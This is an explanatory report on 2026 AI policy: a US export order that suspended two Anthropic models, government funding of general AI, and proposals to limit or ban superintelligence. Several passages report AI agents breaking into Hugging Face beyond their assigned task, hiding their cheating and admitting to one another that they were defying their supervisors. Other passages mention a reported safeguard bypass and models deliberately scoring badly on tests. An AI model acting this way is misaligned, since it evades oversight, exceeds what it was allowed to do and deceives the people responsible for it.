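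The government was concerned about the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws, but its order ended every use of them. People who used Fable 5 to draft contracts or write in a second language lost access, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce targeted the models themselves, not particular outputs.

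Withdrawing a specialised hacking tool would have affected mainly security staff, but a general model has no separate hacking part to withdraw. The only way to block one ability at short notice is to screen for its use. Rozenshtein therefore argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the case for a blanket ban depends on whether Anthropic's filters worked, which the two sides disputed.

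### What the government and Anthropic said

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science advisers, gave the government's account. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown a way to bypass the safeguards, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," he wrote, according to The Tribune's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*. Sacks said the government had issued the export control "reluctantly" and that he found it hard to see a bypass that made a cyberweapon usable as anything but serious. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

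Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. In its later tests, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. It warned that a general standard of recalling models over narrow bypasses would halt essentially all new releases by leading developers.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in giving this account, but an outsider supported the main point. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, described the behaviour as ordinary code repair plus several manual steps. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes her and harshly criticises the order but still holds that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked. Officials who lack time to check a report may reasonably prefer a pause, and a company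 can agree to one without conceding that the report is right.

The two sides settled the matter with a new classifier, trained by Anthropic, that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. On 26 June Commerce allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reconsider, according to Frenkel and Swanson in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*.

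### Objections to the order and the framework

The legal basis for the order was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had for years held that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown suggests that in future Commerce could publish a narrower control on the technical features that worry it, so that every developer knows the threshold.

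Such a threshold could apply to abilities rather than whole models. In October 2026, China proposed draft controls closer to this, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. But a good general programming model can also find flaws, so officials would still have to decide whether the restriction covered it.

The larger complaint was that the framework, which the executive order had called voluntary, in practice required developers to get government approval. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The government approved a broad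 launch in July. Commentators with quite different politics made the same complaint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer.

Neither side of this argument necessarily rejects a government power to restrict models. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate and wants Congress to create a temporary power of this kind, with disclosure and access to the courts. Amodei had argued days before the order that the government should be able to block dangerous releases. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, considers review before release reasonable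 in principle and compares it with older export rules on encryption. Under those rules, the government published the key length at which controls began but kept its assessment methods secret.

The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

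At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* observes that the United States cannot switch off Chinese open-weight models, because customers can download them and run them anywhere. A customer who moves to one for that reason is also no longer subject to screening, product limits or staged access, only to any restrictions the developer built into the weights.

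## Whether governments should promote or limit general systems

The order that switched off Fable 5 for 19 days was an emergency measure aimed at one ability. Some lawmakers and researchers want governments to go further and stop developers from building the most general systems. Many governments are funding more capable general models, although few describe breadth itself as the aim.

### What governments fund

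Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI that does it much better. Official plans seldom set either as a target.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to win a race for leadership in AI through lighter regulation, more data centres and exports of American technology. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He was probably promoting AI in general, since Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he also wants government documents to replace "artificial" with "super" because "artificial" sounds fake.

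A bill in Congress, summarised by BillTrack50, calls for a committee of senior defence officials to track progress towards AGI, assess what adversaries could do with it and write a strategy for adopting it. The bill would prepare the armed forces for AGI without making it a national goal.

How to read China's position depends partly on translation. In April 2023 the Politburo, a top body of the Communist Party, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about the use of AI, and sets targets for AI devices and agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

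The EU's AI Continent plan of April 2025 describes the next generation of models as a step towards AGI, but it funds computing. It aims to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By the earlier calculation, one gigafactory's chips could take a model past the EU's own 10^25 threshold for systemic risk in about three days.

In 2025 the South Korean government launched a competition for Korean teams to build models that reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models. Because this target is relative, it commits the country to following the leaders towards greater generality, whether or not the government has decided that this is desirable.

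### The reasons governments give

Governments usually justify this spending by growth, science, security and independence. The economist Daron Acemoglu used a simple formula in 2024 to estimate the effect on growth:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI does profitably × average cost saving on them

Acemoglu estimated that AI would do 4.6% of tasks and save 14.4% on each, which gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years. Those inputs reflected much weaker models than today's, so the result is out of date. If AI did 25% of tasks and saved 25% on each, the gain would be about 6%.

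Breadth raises the first number in the formula, which is why it appeals to finance ministries. However, the result is the same whether one general system does all the tasks or a thousand specialised systems share them. The economic case for a general system rests on the many small tasks for which nobody would pay to build a specialised one.

The evidence from science is mixed. General reasoning models overtook specialist ones at the Mathematical Olympiad, but specialist models still do well on molecular and weather data. The US government seems to accept this in practice. Its Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to build foundation models for science from federal research data.

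Security is a good reason to want access to strong general models, because the programming skill that finds a flaw also helps repair it. Trump made a more ambitious version of this argument in September, when he said, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His claim is true only if the winner keeps the lead and controls the system.

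A lead in general systems may not last, and leading developers may not keep control of their models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored far higher than its predecessor at hacking, so a lead in one ability can shrink within a single release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were supposed to be under the control of a leading American developer.

The loss of two American models in June strengthened the argument from independence. But a country that downloads open weights is already protected against a foreign shutdown, and it doesn't need the most general model to keep its hospitals and ministries running. Training its own model also lets it know what went into the training data, which matters because a buyer may not be able to find hidden misbehaviour by testing.

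### Bounded services

In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than a single general system. Each service takes a defined request, works within a set budget of time and computing, returns a result and stops. Some services develop new ones, so the collection as a whole can do as many kinds of work as people ask for. No part of it needs to pursue long-term goals of its own.

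A lender might use one service to score an application, another to draft the refusal letter and a third to check the letter against the law. The lender could test each one separately, and replacing the drafting service would leave the scoring service unchanged. The weak point would be the connections between them. In the earlier hospital example, recalibrating one system could disrupt two others that relied on its scores.

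Developers later trained single models for many tasks, largely because that was cheaper and worked better. Drexler's idea still applies to the products built on them, since a firm can give a general model one task, a short list of tools and a time limit. But the July break-in showed that assigning a task does not confine a system to it, so any limits have to be enforced outside the model, through permissions and barriers it cannot get round.

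Microsoft has stated a similar preference as a developer. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, wrote in November 2025 that the company wanted "humanist superintelligence", which would work on particular problems within limits rather than being unbounded and highly autonomous. Medicine was one of his main examples. Microsoft's own diagnostic system from earlier that year had a general language model play a panel of doctors, who ordered tests and challenged each other's conclusions. Since this narrow product used a general model, the preference concerns what Microsoft builds with a model more than how broad the model is.

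### Closing the gates to autonomous general systems

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped to found the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to set legal limits on general systems. Aguirre (2023) argued for closing the "gates" to smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose AI. *Keep the Future Human*, his 2025 rewrite of that essay, defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A driverless car is autonomous and intelligent but not general. AlphaFold is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous, and GPT-4, as a chatbot, was intelligent and general but not very autonomous.

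Aguirre would keep these as "tool AI" and prohibit systems that go too far on all three properties at once. The essay also proposes capping computation at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it. The hypothetical 100,000-chip cluster used earlier would reach the training cap in about nine and a half months.

*Keep the Future Human* argues that tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AGI, and that giving up AGI would improve national security. It says more cautiously that tool AI is "probably, in principle" manageable.

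The three-property test has an advantage over a test of breadth alone because it leaves ordinary chatbots and specialist scientific systems legal. Its main difficulty is that customers can easily add autonomy. They can connect a general model to a browser and a file store and let it run for hours without changing its weights. A regulator would therefore have to police what every customer builds, or restrict any strong general model in advance as a potential agent.

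By September 2026 Aguirre was proposing a conditional rule, which Marcus (2026) quotes with approval in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Under it, developers could keep building narrow tools, and systems well below the frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. For anything stronger on the combination of the three properties, they would first have to convince a capable independent authority that they could control it.

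That would put the burden of proof on the developer and give it a reason to fund safety research. But no amount of testing can prove that a general system will never fail, as the earlier arithmetic on clean tests showed. The authority would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and requiring certainty would amount to a ban.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most far-reaching proposal in the US Congress on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents in that attack had tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

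Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. Their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A good chatbot might well have met that definition. The introduced version requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

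Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill's summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations.

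The EU uses the same figure to presume systemic risk, but it requires the developer to test the model and manage its risks, while under the American bill the developer would have to stop. The EU also applies the figure only to general-purpose models, whereas the bill, as Stan describes its definition, would pause even a weather model that used enough computing. Because the pause would last until the department has its staff, a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

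A separate ban applies to systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six such characteristics in the bill and explains that any one is enough to trigger the ban. The list below compares five of them with what existing systems do.

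| Precursor trait | Existing systems |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | METR attributes most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to its use of AI in research |
| Getting past restrictions to hack computers | OpenAI's models did this to Hugging Face |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Developers restrict answers on biology because of this risk |
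| Deceiving people | OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating |
| Changing its own functions | Some agents can update their own weights |

Reason reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. Whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is arguable, but the bill also covers automating research. Its sponsors say in their press release that today's models can already automate research and hack into computers. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading developers' current systems.

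That may be partly what the sponsors intend, since they promise in the same press release to halt dangerous abilities immediately. The ban on possession would have a stranger effect, because on a literal reading a firm that had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro to check its own software for flaws could be breaking the law. The bill's penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

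The bill has supporters inside the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. By November he was calling for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. A narrower bill would avoid some of the problems with the list, but lawmakers would have to define recursive self-improvement, which the current bill mentions once without defining.

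Other legislators have proposed bans. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes parallel bills in the United States and Britain. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries, and quotes a backer of the British proposal who argues that a truly sovereign country cannot allow superintelligent AI. Governments elsewhere cite sovereignty as a reason to build stronger models.

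### Where a limit would fall

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, supports a federal AI agency and might accept a pause lasting years. He opposes the Sanders–Casar bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral, and because he considers it naive about benchmarks. The measurement problems described earlier support his objection about benchmarks. The meaning of "most domains" depends on how one divides up human abilities, and "human performance" could mean that of a typical adult or the best specialist. Aguirre finds the latter ambiguity in the phrase "human-level AI" too.

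Marcus also worries that authoritarian governments would game the rules. A regulator could check whether American companies had made their models score badly on purpose, but it would have much less access abroad.

A limit may still be possible. Lawmakers often set thresholds on continuous quantities, such as blood alcohol, and accept some odd results near them. But nobody can calibrate a threshold for superintelligence against past cases, as traffic authorities did with accidents, and an engineer who crossed it could face 20 years in prison. A definition tied to particular abilities that testers can check, such as breaking into a defended network unaided, would be easier to enforce. It would also regulate those abilities rather than generality.

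Keeping systems narrow would not make them safe either. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took a model that designed drug molecules and changed its scoring to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have had to make the chemicals, which is the hard part. But the model could not chat, browse or plan, so a rule against general autonomous systems would not have covered it.

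Supporters of tool AI can fairly reply that a narrow system's dangers are easier to anticipate. Anyone who knows that a model scores toxicity can guess how it might be misused, and the company can protect that one model. But staying narrow means giving up performance wherever general methods are better, as well as help with the small tasks that no specialised system covers. How much that matters depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is, and they disagree about that far more than about the usefulness of chatbots.

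### If rivals do not stop

In RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026), a hostile article about the bill, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, predicts that China is unlikely to follow if the United States stops. The argument depends on how a country values each outcome. In this invented example, higher numbers are better for the country choosing:

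| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Country stops | 4 | 0 |
| Country continues | 3 | 1 |

If q is the chance that the rival stops, stopping is worth 4q on average and continuing is worth 3q + (1 − q). Stopping is better when q is above one half. Inspections and a treaty would help by giving each side better evidence of what the other was doing.

If being the only country to build superintelligence is worth 5 instead of 3, continuing is better whatever the rival does, and each side will be tempted to cheat on any agreement. Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins implies payoffs like these. Sanders thinks even the winner could lose control of the system, which would make winning worth less. The disagreement about China is therefore partly about whether anyone can control the technology.

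Stopping alone is hard to justify in either case, because if superintelligence threatens everybody, a ban in one country doesn't remove the threat. A US ban could still delay it, since most leading developers are American. The bill's sponsors want the United States to pursue international agreements and use export controls. Roll Call reports that Casar has heard objections, including from the technology industry, to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

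The evidence about China is more mixed than either camp suggests. Moonshot filtered hacking material out of its model's training, and China has proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware. But both measures limit particular abilities, and neither shows a willingness to stop developing general systems. The American government hasn't shown that willingness either. Trump told the UN that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Representative Ro Khanna has asked for something more modest than a halt, an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, which would be useful even if neither country stopped.

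### Strengthening defences and leaving generality alone

A third group would neither promote generality nor limit it. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that if an AI system commits fraud, hacks a network or breaks privacy law, governments should enforce existing laws and fill any gaps with narrow rules. He would respond to the Hugging Face attack by giving businesses and individuals better access to the latest defensive tools. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a fuller case for resilience in their 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology". They warn that trying to restrict AI to a few trusted parties concentrates power.

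Blaze Media's *Bern notice* raises a related objection to the Sanders–Casar bill, that a cabinet department deciding which systems may proceed would be open to political pressure. In June 2026, OpenAI released a model only to a small group at the government's request, which makes that concern more than hypothetical. The concern also applies to a government that promotes AI, since whoever hands out chips and grants can choose favourites.

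Defences against a dangerous ability take time to build, and the time available depends on how much it costs others to copy that ability. At the rate of decline assumed earlier for training compute, a $300 million model with a dangerous skill would cost about $11 million after three years, which many more groups could afford. Software companies could fix many flaws in three years, but health services might not be able to prepare for a new pathogen. If the first developer publishes the model's weights, others get the skill immediately.

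Limits and defences can work together, because a temporary restriction on the strongest models gives defenders longer to prepare. Raus's approach is weakest where the harm is irreversible or there is nobody to punish. Under existing law, courts can punish a criminal who uses an agent to steal money, but it is less clear whom they would punish when an agent attacks another company on its own initiative during a test.

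Xavier also argues that public institutions should decide in advance what they will do if certain abilities or patterns of incidents appear, such as tightening access, requiring an independent review or suspending a system. Xavier rejects both waiting for proof and imposing broad restrictions based on speculation. The OECD's scenarios for AI up to 2030 range from a plateau to accelerating progress, and Xavier's rules are meant to work in any of them. Nobody has tested this framework in practice, and it was designed for public bodies that use AI rather than for the companies that train it.

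A 2025 US Senate bill, reproduced on Congress.wiki, would apply a similar idea to developers. It would set up a federal programme to test advanced systems and require the responsible department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the results, within 360 days of the bill becoming law. The programme would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including possible nationalisation.
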